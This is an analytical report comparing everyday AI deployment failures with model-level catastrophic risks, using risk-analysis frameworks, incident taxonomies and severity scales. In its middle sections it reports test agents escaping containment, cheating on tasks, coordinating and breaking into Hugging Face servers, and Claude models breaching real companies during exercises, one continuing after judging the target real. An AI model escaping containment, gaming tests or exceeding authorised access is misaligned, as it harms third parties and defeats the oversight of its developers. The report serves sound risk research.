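# Comparing AI deployment failures with model-level catastrophic risks: likelihood, severity and where effort should go

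## The two kinds of AI risk and why they are compared

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems in customer service, health care and many other products and services. These systems often make ordinary mistakes, most of which do little harm. Some researchers, and some of the companies that develop the most capable systems, also fear much larger harms, such as a pandemic started with an AI system's help, an attack on a country's power supply, or a system that people can no longer control. Governments and companies have limited money and attention, so they have to judge how likely each kind of harm is, how bad it would be, and how much effort it deserves.

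Air Canada's chatbot is a well-known example of the ordinary kind. After a death in the family, a passenger asked it about bereavement fares and got a detailed but wrong answer. The dispute was over part of the price of an air ticket, and the airline denied liability partly on the ground that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". *Najveći AI incidenti mnogo su prozaičniji od očekivanog*, in the Croatian magazine Mreža, recounts that the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for what appeared on its own platform.

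The usual example of the larger kind of risk is a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. No completed case is publicly known, and the evidence consists of attempts and warning signs. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* relays a report by the AI company Anthropic about a scientist who used its model, Claude, to plan research that could insert mutations into bird flu and make the virus more transmissible. Planning such research is far from making a weapon, which would still take a laboratory and some expertise. But if an engineered virus spread, it could kill many people, a far greater harm than repeated mistaken fare quotes would cause.

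### The model and the application layer

A model is the trained AI network, apart from any product. Most of this debate concerns language models, which take in text and produce more text. The application layer is everything a company builds around the model to make a product: the instructions and data it supplies, the tools and permissions it grants, the interface, and the people who supervise the result. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* draws a similar distinction between "invention", meaning new AI methods such as language models, and "innovation", meaning products and applications that consumers and businesses can use.

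The airline's mistake was in the application layer. Nobody planned to mislead a customer, as Mreža points out, but somebody decided that a chatbot could answer with authority on rules and payments without a human check. A better model might have given wrong answers less often, but it would not have changed the decision to present unchecked answers as the airline's official position. The airline could have prevented the loss without changing the model, e.g. by sending every question about bereavement fares to a clerk.

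In the biological weapon example, most of the danger comes from what the model can do for an attacker: recall the literature on a virus, plan an experiment, or find the error in one that failed. The application layer still matters, since a company can filter requests or check who its customers are, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor even deny that safety is a property of models at all. But a model without the relevant knowledge would give an attacker little help, however carelessly a company ran the product around it.

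### The terms of the comparison

A *deployment failure* is harm that comes from how people build, connect, supervise or use an AI system, and that does not require an unusually dangerous capability. A *model-level catastrophic risk* is the chance of very large harm caused mainly by what a model can do or tends to do. Such harm could come from *misuse*, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, or from *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. At the extreme, misalignment ends in loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) reserves "catastrophic misuse" for events on a national or global scale that would radically worsen the course of events, and this report uses "catastrophic" in roughly that sense.

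The two kinds of risk differ in how much the harm depends on exceptional AI capability, not in whether anyone intended it. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts harm into six mechanisms. Harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems are intentional; AI failures, failures of human oversight and "integration harm" are unintentional. Most deployment failures are unintentional, but misuse occurs in both kinds of risk. For example, a fraudster who uses a faked video to make a story more convincing is misusing AI, but the fraud counts as a deployment failure because it needs no unusually dangerous capability.

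Size does not cleanly separate the two kinds of risk either. Big Technology relays a report that the US military, acting on a chatbot's inaccurate output, nearly had armed troops board a Chinese ship before calling the operation off at the last moment. If the report is right, the same type of mistake as the airline's, an unchecked answer that people treated as reliable, came close to causing a clash between nuclear powers. Deployment failures are usually small, but they can be enormous, and their definition does not depend on size.

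The security incidents of summer 2026 are the hardest cases to classify. According to *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026), AI companies ran badly designed experiments that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not yet released the models, so nothing had gone wrong in commercial use, and the paper treats the episode as a new problem that calls for rules on development itself. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes how observers split over such reports. Some saw independent intelligences that threaten human existence, while others blamed poor programming and bad security practice. Both readings have some merit, because the break-ins required capable models and people who failed to contain them. A definition based on the *main* cause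 therefore leaves room for argument about such cases, and anyone who adds up the two kinds of harm should count each case under only one of them.

Alignment is also distinct from safety. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticises AI researchers for often treating a system as safe if it does what its makers intend. In safety engineering, which is used for aircraft and power stations, safety means not harming people, the environment or property. A system can meet its specification perfectly and still cause such harm. For example, a model that helps a user plan an attack is dangerous even though it violates no one's instructions.

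Khlaaf also supplies the terms for the estimates. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm. In the airline's case, it was a chatbot that could state fare rules without anyone checking them. In the weapon case, it would be a capable model available to someone who has a laboratory and wants to kill. Risk combines a hazard with its likelihood and severity. *Likelihood* is the probability that the harm occurs within a stated period, and *severity* is the size of the harm if it does. It can be reasonable to worry about a hazard without estimating either, but that worry is not an estimate of risk.

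### Three questions and one sum

Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick gave risk analysis its standard form in 1981, in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*. In their account, a risk assessment answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The result is a list of triples (*s*, *p*, *x*), each giving a scenario, its probability and the size of the harm. For the airline, *s* is a wrong answer about a fare, *p* is close to 1 for a chatbot that handles enough conversations, and *x* is a few hundred dollars. For the weapon, *s* is a long chain of events that all have to succeed, *p* is small and very uncertain, and *x* might be millions of lives.

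The simplest way to put both on one scale is *expected loss*, the sum over all outcomes of probability times size of harm:

expected loss = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*x*ₙ

Suppose, for illustration, that deployment failures happen 2 million times a year and cost $500 each, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Suppose also that a model-level catastrophe would cost $5 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. Its expected loss is $5 billion a year, five times as much. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 instead, the expected loss would be $500 million a year, half that of deployment failures. It would take thousands of years of records to tell those two probabilities apart by counting catastrophes, so the ranking depends on an estimate that has to come from reasoning about how a catastrophe might unfold or from expert judgement.

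Kaplan and Garrick distrusted expected loss as a single measure of risk, because multiplying probability by consequence makes a frequent small loss look the same as a rare huge one. They thought the two were obviously different. A company can budget for 2 million small refunds, but neither the company nor the people who would die can budget for a pandemic. Kaplan and Garrick therefore preferred to consider the whole list of triples and treat expected loss as one summary of it.

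### The dispute over lawmakers' attention

An essay in MIT Technology Review of 26 October 2026 complains that lawmakers guard against the worst outcomes and neglect common harms. A 2023 article in Scientific American had already made the same complaint. It listed wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography (sexual images of real people faked with AI), and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. It called these the real threat, "and not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity". Branko Marcetic makes the same case in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He also links the two risks, arguing that exaggerated claims about what AI can do have encouraged its use in war and medicine, where it is not ready.

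In its strongest form, the position is that the victims of common harm already exist and anyone can find them, and that the causes are mundane and the remedies mostly familiar. On this view, a legislature that spends its session on a disaster that may never come leaves those people unprotected in exchange for a benefit nobody can measure.

A draft bill that Anthropic supports shows what the critics have in mind. According to Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, regulators would block a model's release if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause around $1 billion in damage. A single fare dispute falls far below that threshold. Yet the 2 million assumed failures above also add up to $1 billion a year, and a threshold applied to one event at a time would miss all of them. The threshold would trigger one government power and leave the rest of the law in place,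 including the ordinary law that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot. Zeteo is therefore wrong to read it as permission to kill up to 50 people.

The complaint about lawmakers also fits what they discuss better than what they have enacted, at least in Washington. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that an argument over slowing the most advanced AI dominated US technology policy that month. But Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and the accord that AI executives signed with President Trump on 29 September was voluntary.

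The opposing position is that a rare event can outweigh many small ones if it is large enough. Its best-known statement is a sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published in 2023 and many leading AI researchers signed. The signatories, as quoted in Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, called for preventing human extinction by AI to be a global priority, in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The argument rests partly on expected loss and partly on irreversibility, because people can learn from small failures and repair them, but a large enough catastrophe leaves no one able to apply the lesson. On this view, the absence of a catastrophe so far is little reassurance, and Big Technology accuses the AI industry of waiting for a disaster before acting to prevent the next one. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the arguments for extinction by AI, concede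 in AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* that societies spend too little on defence against catastrophes such as pandemics.

The argument's weak point is the probability estimate. If severity alone can give any imaginable disaster priority, the argument favours whoever imagines the largest one. Windows on Theory therefore argues that safety restrictions should respond to specific, measurable risks, and Breakthrough Journal calls for scrutiny of the actual pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind precise-looking figures.

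The two camps disagree less about misuse than their slogans suggest. Il Foglio's *Why we won’t die buried under a mountain of AI-generated paper clips* (2026) dismisses a machine rebellion as science fiction but calls AI-assisted terrorism and cyberattacks a real risk. Breakthrough Journal doubts that AI agents act of their own volition but grants that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with them. Much of the remaining disagreement is about loss of control, for which the evidence is hardest to interpret, and about how to divide effort among risks that most people in the debate accept as real.

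### What a comparison has to deliver

A useful comparison ranks the two kinds of harm by size, on a stated measure and over a stated period. It must include the ranking's uncertainty and the assumption that would reverse it. In the example above, a tenfold change in one probability was enough. The comparison must also lead to a decision about money, attention or safeguards. The ranking alone is not enough to make that decision, because the larger risk may also be the one that extra effort reduces least.

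The comparison also needs a baseline. In *Death by AI*, the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that an AI system should be judged against the alternative. He objects to reports that ask whether a driverless taxi ever kills or a chatbot ever gives bad medical advice, because the answer is bound to be yes. Airline staff misquote fares too, so a chatbot adds harm only to the extent that its errors exceed theirs. Bloom adds that people give disturbing cases too much weight. He has small, vivid accidents in mind, but the caution applies equally to an imagined pandemic, which is also vivid. Other risks can get too little attention. The Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* examines how AI companies choose which risks to prioritise, and the "orphan risks" of its title are those they leave out.

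An analyst first sorts failures by cause, size and quality of evidence, and chooses a measure of harm and a time horizon. Records of past incidents can then be used to estimate the risk from common deployment failures, but they are little help with the worst ones, which need methods for extreme events. Model-level catastrophes have no such record, so the analyst has to break the path to each one into steps, estimate each step, and check the result against expert opinion. Once both estimates are on one scale, the analyst can ask how much the ranking depends on its assumptions, how to divide money and attention, and whether a given safeguard belongs in the model, the application layer or the outside world.

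## Sorting failures by cause, size and evidence

People usually describe the dispute as one between mundane deployment failures and speculative model catastrophes. This description combines three questions: where the cause lies ("deployment" or "model"), how large the harm is ("mundane" or "catastrophe"), and whether anyone has observed such harm ("speculative"). An analyst has to consider each question separately, because the answer to one does not settle the others.

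A failure's cause can lie in the model, in the application layer, or in the organisation that develops or uses the system. The organisation is a separate category because some causes, such as a manager's decision to ignore a warning, lie in neither the model nor the application. Three size bands are enough for a first sort. Small harm affects a few people or costs a modest sum, large harm kills people or affects thousands, and very large harm is national or global. Evidence ranges from court findings, through press reports and allegations, to scenarios that have never happened. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, and most of their titles include "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly".

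Three causes and three sizes give nine combinations:

| Main cause | Size | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Small | A language model invents quotations that end up in a court filing | Reported; listed by Atherton |
| Model | Large | An alert system underestimates a major earthquake, and millions of people get no urgent warning | Reported; listed by Atherton |
| Model | Very large | A model helps an attacker make a virus that starts a pandemic | Not observed; attempts and warning signs only |
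| Application layer | Small | An airline's chatbot misstates a fare rule, and no clerk checks it | A tribunal's ruling |
| Application layer | Large | Driver-assistance software hands control back less than a second before a crash | A US regulator's findings, cited by CSET |
| Application layer | Very large | Officers act on an unchecked chatbot answer and start a war between nuclear powers | Not observed; one reported near miss |
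| Organisation | Small | Two newspapers withdraw an opinion article after undisclosed use of an AI assistant | Reported; listed by Atherton |
| Organisation | Large | Police answer so many automated gunshot alerts that they reach emergency calls later | An evaluation in Chicago, cited by CSET |
| Organisation | Very large | Ordinary use of AI by many organisations weakens a society until a shock brings it down | Not observed; scenario only |

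In the table, the strength of the evidence depends on the size of the harm, not its cause. Small and large harms are on record for all three causes, but there is no agreed case of very large harm from any of them. A catastrophe that starts with careless use is therefore as speculative as one that starts with a dangerous model. Some of the placements are debatable. For instance, the invented quotations did harm only because a lawyer filed them.

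### Catastrophe by accumulation

The last row of the table needs an argument, since most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a single overwhelming event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. *Decisive* risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a system far more capable than people. *Accumulative* risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken a society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the second route to climate change, in which minor emissions of greenhouse gas add up to a significant total.

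Kasirzadeh describes four stages by which small harms become a large one. A disturbance begins in one place, such as an error in automated trading. It spreads through connections to other systems, feedback makes it larger, and at some threshold the whole network changes state abruptly. She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. In the story, fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A country might survive any one of these, but each leaves it less able to cope with the next.

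If she is right, an analyst who adds up the direct costs of ordinary failures will get too low a figure. The expected loss over a period would be

*n* × *c* + *q* × *L*

where *n* is the number of failures, *c* their average direct cost, *q* the probability that their combined effect ends in collapse, and *L* the loss in a collapse. Incident records can only inform the first term. Take the assumed figures from the earlier example, $1 billion a year in direct costs and $5 trillion for a catastrophe. An assumed *q* of 1 in 5,000 a year would then add another $1 billion and double the expected loss from deployment failures.

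But nobody has measured *q*, and Kasirzadeh does not try to. Her story is a thought experiment, and she leaves locating the critical threshold to other work. Societies also repair damage between shocks. She allows for partial recoveries but assumes that fragility rises overall, which a sceptic would dispute. Her story also includes small laboratories that use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, which is a model-level risk, so it is not purely about ordinary use. The argument shows that a catastrophe could come from deployment, but gives no reason to think this more or less likely than a decisive catastrophe.

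*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) likewise separates sudden from gradual loss of control. It also draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which minor failures in a complex, tightly connected system can interact and produce a disaster even when each part seems to work as intended and no single component is at fault.

### Sorting by mechanism

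A second way to sort failures is by the path from use to harm. CSET drew six such mechanisms from the AI Incident Database, which differ in who intended the harm and whether the system worked. In harm by design, both the developer and the user want the harmful result, as with apps that make fake nude images of real people. In misuse, only the user wants it. In an attack, an outsider interferes with someone else's AI system.

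Nobody intends harm in the other three mechanisms. An AI failure is an error or bias in the system's output. In Arkansas, an algorithm that allocated home care to disabled people miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of them. A failure of human oversight occurs when the people checking a system accept output they should have rejected. A testing company used voice recognition to look for cheats in an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom, and the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Reviewers should have seen that something was wrong, but they declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. Integration harm comes from a system that works as intended in the wrong setting. Starbucks' scheduling software matched staffing to expected customer numbers, but it gave workers unpredictable hours at short notice.

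The mechanisms are useful because they separate cases that need different remedies. Better software would have helped in Arkansas, but not at Starbucks, where the software worked as intended. A case can involve more than one mechanism, as CSET points out. The visa case is filed under oversight, but the voice recognition also failed.

CSET also concludes that harm has so far been only weakly connected to how capable a model is, since many of the recorded cases involve simple, single-purpose systems. This conclusion is well supported for the past, but it is poor evidence about what more capable models will do. The database holds only past events, and CSET published its analysis in October 2025, before the intrusions of the following summer.

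One of Chin's seven dimensions for sorting risks separates models that fail at something people want from models that succeed at something people do not want. CSET's category of AI failure, which covers errors, malfunctions and biased output, fits the first kind much better than the second. The Arkansas algorithm did its job badly, whereas an AI system that breaks into a company's servers is dangerous because it is capable. Calling both "failures" obscures the difference that matters most for catastrophic risk.

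### A procedure for events with several causes

A single label suits an event with a single cause, and few serious incidents have only one. The following procedure keeps the others on record:

1. List the causes, looking in turn at the model, the application layer and the organisation.
2. Ask of each cause whether the harm would have happened if that cause alone had been absent.
3. Record every cause whose absence would have prevented the harm, and mark the event as shared if those causes belong to both kinds of risk.

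The second step is what lawyers call the "but-for" test. Some cause in the model nearly always passes this test, because the model produced the output. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, would have done no harm if its answer about fares had been correct. But a cause counts towards model-level risk only if it is a dangerous capability or misalignment. An ordinary wrong answer is neither, so the fare dispute remains a deployment failure.

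The test has a known weakness when two causes are each sufficient by themselves. Removing either one changes nothing, so the test wrongly rules out both. An investigator who suspects this should imagine removing them together. Investigators also cannot assign the causes percentages that add up to 100, because when two causes are both necessary, removing either prevents all of the harm.

Answers at the second step are guesses unless someone can rerun the event with one factor changed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, has proposed independent investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Without that access, outsiders have to rely on the developer's account of why its model misbehaved.

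### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. The models ran as *agents*, meaning they could take actions, such as running code, as well as produce text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents the company had meant to keep offline and separate from one another found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. They then broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

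The effort gained the agents nothing. Most of them already had the right answers from cheating, but continued because they had misjudged how OpenAI scored the test.

The procedure gives a long list of causes:

| Cause | Where it lay | Would its absence alone have prevented the intrusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at finding and combining security flaws | Model | Almost certainly |
| Tendency to cheat, persist and join unauthorised work | Model | Probably; some agents saw what the others were doing and refused to join |
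| Tasks that may have had no solution | Application layer | Probably; the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the test but 93% of those the agents discussed |
| Usual product safeguards not applied | Application layer | Probably; the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of over 100 in some later tests with the normal product set-up |
| One particular flaw in an internal software service | Application layer | No; the agents found another way out after OpenAI had rebuilt the service |
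| Early warnings not passed on or acted upon | Organisation | Probably, if the company had stopped the tests |

The hundredfold reduction is the best evidence in the table because OpenAI changed the set-up and measured the result, but it is still short of proof. If we assume the same factor would have applied evenly to the 700 or so attackers, about seven would have remained, and they might have been enough.

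The organisational cause is also a matter of judgement. OpenAI believes the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. But an alert only helps if someone acts on it, and CyberScoop's article *OpenAI* reports that a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June and the run continued. An internal team had seen unauthorised messages and internet access a month earlier.

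Most of this comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the causes are divided. Some independent evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises for METR. But that work examined the models' behaviour, so the claims about what better safeguards would have achieved still rest mainly on OpenAI's own tests.

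### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it announced that in six of them its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the models were taking part in hacking exercises against fictional targets. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but an outside testing partner's set-up had left a connection open without either company knowing.

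In the most serious case, a model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A third model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the system was real and not part of the exercise.

Closing the connection would have prevented all three breaches, so the set-up passes the but-for test. The models' ability to break into systems also passes, although they used only basic techniques. Their tendencies are harder to assess. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) relays Anthropic's statement that the first case was the only one in which a model continued after judging that it was probably in a real environment. In two of that case's four runs, it had decided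 that the company was a deliberate part of the exercise. The third case suggests that a model that stopped at the first sign of a real system would have done less damage in the first case, but even the third model stopped only after it had broken in. The three exercises also differed too much for a controlled comparison. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic about the model that stopped, but said it needed more tests to be sure, according to Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026).

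### Meta's support bot

The third event is much easier to place. Atherton lists a report, dated 31 May 2026, that an AI support bot run by Meta enabled takeovers of high-profile Instagram accounts. The listing omits how this happened, so any list of causes is provisional. The likely causes are a person who wanted the accounts, a bot that accepted requests it should have refused, and a decision to give the bot permission to affect account access. Without that permission, the bot could hardly have enabled a takeover. In CSET's terms, the event looks like misuse combined with an AI failure.

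Nothing in the report suggests that the bot had an unusually dangerous capability. Fraudsters have long persuaded human support staff to hand over other people's accounts, and a bot can make the same mistake without advanced capabilities. The case is therefore a deployment failure, even though somebody probably exploited it on purpose.

### Why both sides claim the same incidents

The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents belong to both classes because each required a capable model and a leaky test environment. Each side of the dispute can correctly say that the harm would not have happened without its preferred cause.

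Breakthrough Journal argues that the incidents were deployment failures. It says the agents were given impossible tasks in a poorly secured environment, with standard safeguards deliberately turned off, and used tactics that their training had rewarded. It compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits, and sees no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released products with reasonable safeguards. That last point fairly limits what the incidents can prove. But the explanation includes a cause in the model, since a tendency to cheat still belongs to the model if it was learned in training.

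OpenAI itself supports the case for a model-level risk. It calls the incident a "warning shot" and, as CyberScoop reports, considers it a failure of alignment as much as of security. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. However, the capability may not have been exceptional. Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, argued in Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) that technology available well outside the leading laboratories could carry out such breaches. If he is right, the incident looks more like an ordinary security failure, but the hazard is also more widespread than OpenAI's account implies.

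Accounts of the Anthropic breaches also disagree about whether the models escaped. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that they "broke out" of their test environment. Anthropic maintains that none of them tried to escape, and describes the breaches as closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. The open connection supports Anthropic's description, but one model carried on after recognising that a system was probably real, which fits that description less well. Official records can also obscure such distinctions. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes the breaches to a malfunction caused by misconfiguration, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) also describes a malfunction. A count of causes based on those two labels would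 miss that the OpenAI agents found their own way out, while the Anthropic models had an open connection from the start.

The remaining dispute is mostly about a forecast. Sceptics expect companies to learn to contain their models, as engineers learned to contain other hazardous machines, while others expect capabilities to outpace containment. The two incidents cannot settle which forecast is right. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. This is right about unauthorised intrusions by models under test, but nobody has yet observed a very large harm from such an intrusion.

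The label an analyst gives shared incidents can change which category ranks first, even if the analyst counts their harm only once. Suppose deployment failures cost $50 million, model-level events $40 million and shared events $20 million. The total is $110 million however the shared events are labelled. Counting them as deployment failures puts deployment ahead by $70 million to $40 million, while counting them as model-level events puts that category ahead by $60 million to $50 million. When the label can reverse the ranking, the analyst should keep the shared events on a separate line and give the result both ways.

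## Choosing a measure of harm and a time horizon

All the harm in that example was measured in dollars, so it was easy to add up. Real failures also kill people, expose private records and disrupt elections, and an analyst has to decide whether and how to combine these harms into one measure. The choice of unit, like the choice of label, can reverse a ranking.

### Deaths, dollars and harms that fit neither

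CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* reports that people who classified cases from the AI Incident Database identified death more consistently than any other harm. But a death count leaves out the airline's misquoted fare and the Instagram account takeovers, as well as injuries and the number of years the victims had left. Health economists deal with part of this problem by counting years of healthy life lost.

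Measuring harm in money covers more kinds of harm than counting deaths does. Deaths are usually included using the *value of a statistical life*, the amount a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value is $10 million. US government agencies use figures of about that size or somewhat higher.

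The ranking of the two kinds of risk can depend on the unit of harm. Suppose that each year deployment failures kill 20 people and cost $3 billion in property and income, while model-level risks have an expected toll of 100 deaths and $500 million. Model-level risks are worse if only deaths count, but deployment failures are worse if only money does. If a life is valued at $10 million, the totals are $3.2 billion for deployment failures and $1.5 billion for model-level risks. Model-level risks have the higher total only if a life is valued at more than about $31 million.

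The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks that individuals face, so it does not extend well to the largest disasters. Multiplying $10 million by 8 billion people gives $80 quadrillion, roughly 700 times what the world produces in a year, and nobody has a sound way to check that figure. The value also rises with income, so an analyst who uses each country's own figure gives less weight to a death in a poor country. Measuring harm as lost total wealth can miss fraud, which moves money from the victim to the thief and may leave the total unchanged. It also counts a $500 loss the same for a poor family as for a rich one, although the money matters more to the poor family.

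Some harms are hard to measure in either unit. CSET calls harm *tangible* if it is material and observable, such as a broken arm or lost income. *Intangible* harm, such as a loss of privacy or damage to democratic norms, may have visible effects, but outsiders generally cannot observe the harm itself. Both kinds occurred when the Dutch tax authority used a system that wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The system counted a second nationality as a sign of risk, so it accused immigrant families disproportionately. An auditor could add up the benefits that families lost, but the total would not capture this unequal treatment.

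CSET's annotators often disagreed about whether intangible harm had occurred. In one case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call the effect on fans disappointment, and others might call it emotional distress.

An analyst can still put a price on such harms, for instance by asking what people would pay to keep their records private. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that discrimination and human-rights harms are hard to estimate clearly, and warns that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision. Reporting these harms separately and in their own units, such as the number of people whose records leaked or the number of voters wrongly removed from a register, is usually safer. However, this leaves no single total, so readers who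 want a ranking have to weigh the harms themselves.

### The five-level severity scale

A severity scale avoids explicit prices by describing a series of steps for each kind of harm. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses one with ten kinds of harm and five levels. CSET supplied the kinds of harm but left severity to later work. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, rated incidents on a severity scale based on CSET's categories, and Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adapted this earlier work for a survey of 272 experts. Four of the ten kinds of harm show how it works:

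| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None, or minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
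| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on more than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across a society | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | A total surveillance state or global loss of privacy | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian rule that nobody can end |

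If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the rater uses the highest level that applies. A breach that exposes 2 million people's data and costs $5 million is therefore rated severe based on the privacy column alone.

The money column has no category for a loss of $50 billion, which is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic floor at $10 billion. After a pilot test they raised it to $100 billion, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but they did not raise the top of "severe" to match. They acknowledge the gap, but a rater who expects a $50 billion loss still has to round it up or down.

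The columns also don't match one another. If each life is valued at $10 million, the minimum of one million deaths for the top level is worth $10 trillion, 100 times the minimum financial loss for that level. A risk can therefore reach "catastrophic" much more easily through financial loss than through deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also note that the experts may have focused on one kind of harm and neglected others, so two experts who both answered "catastrophic" may have had very different events in mind.

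For deployment failures, it matters even more whether the scale applies to one event or to a total. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a version of the scale with 13 kinds of harm to rate each incident separately, so it misses harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses. The 2 million small failures assumed earlier would each be negligible, but their yearly total would be severe. Experts in the survey were asked how likely each level of harm was over five years. That wording fits a total better than a single event, but an expert could have read it either way.

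### California's legal threshold

In California law, "catastrophic" starts much lower. The state enacted SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

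- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

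On the five-level scale, 51 deaths would be only "substantial", while a loss of just over $1 billion would be "severe". The survey's floor for a catastrophe is 20,000 times the statute's in deaths and 100 times the statute's in money. The statute's two figures match each other better, since 50 lives at $10 million each come to $500 million, half the property threshold. The number of people was partly negotiated. An earlier version of the bill set it at more than 100, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

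A low threshold makes sense given what the law requires. Large developers have to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and developers have to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Planning for an event that turns out to be merely very bad wastes little. But the definition is a poor measure for comparing the two kinds of AI risk, because its list of conduct excludes most deployment failures. It would not cover 60 deaths caused by a medical chatbot's bad advice, or 60 fatal driverless car crashes on different days.

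### Why averaging the levels misleads

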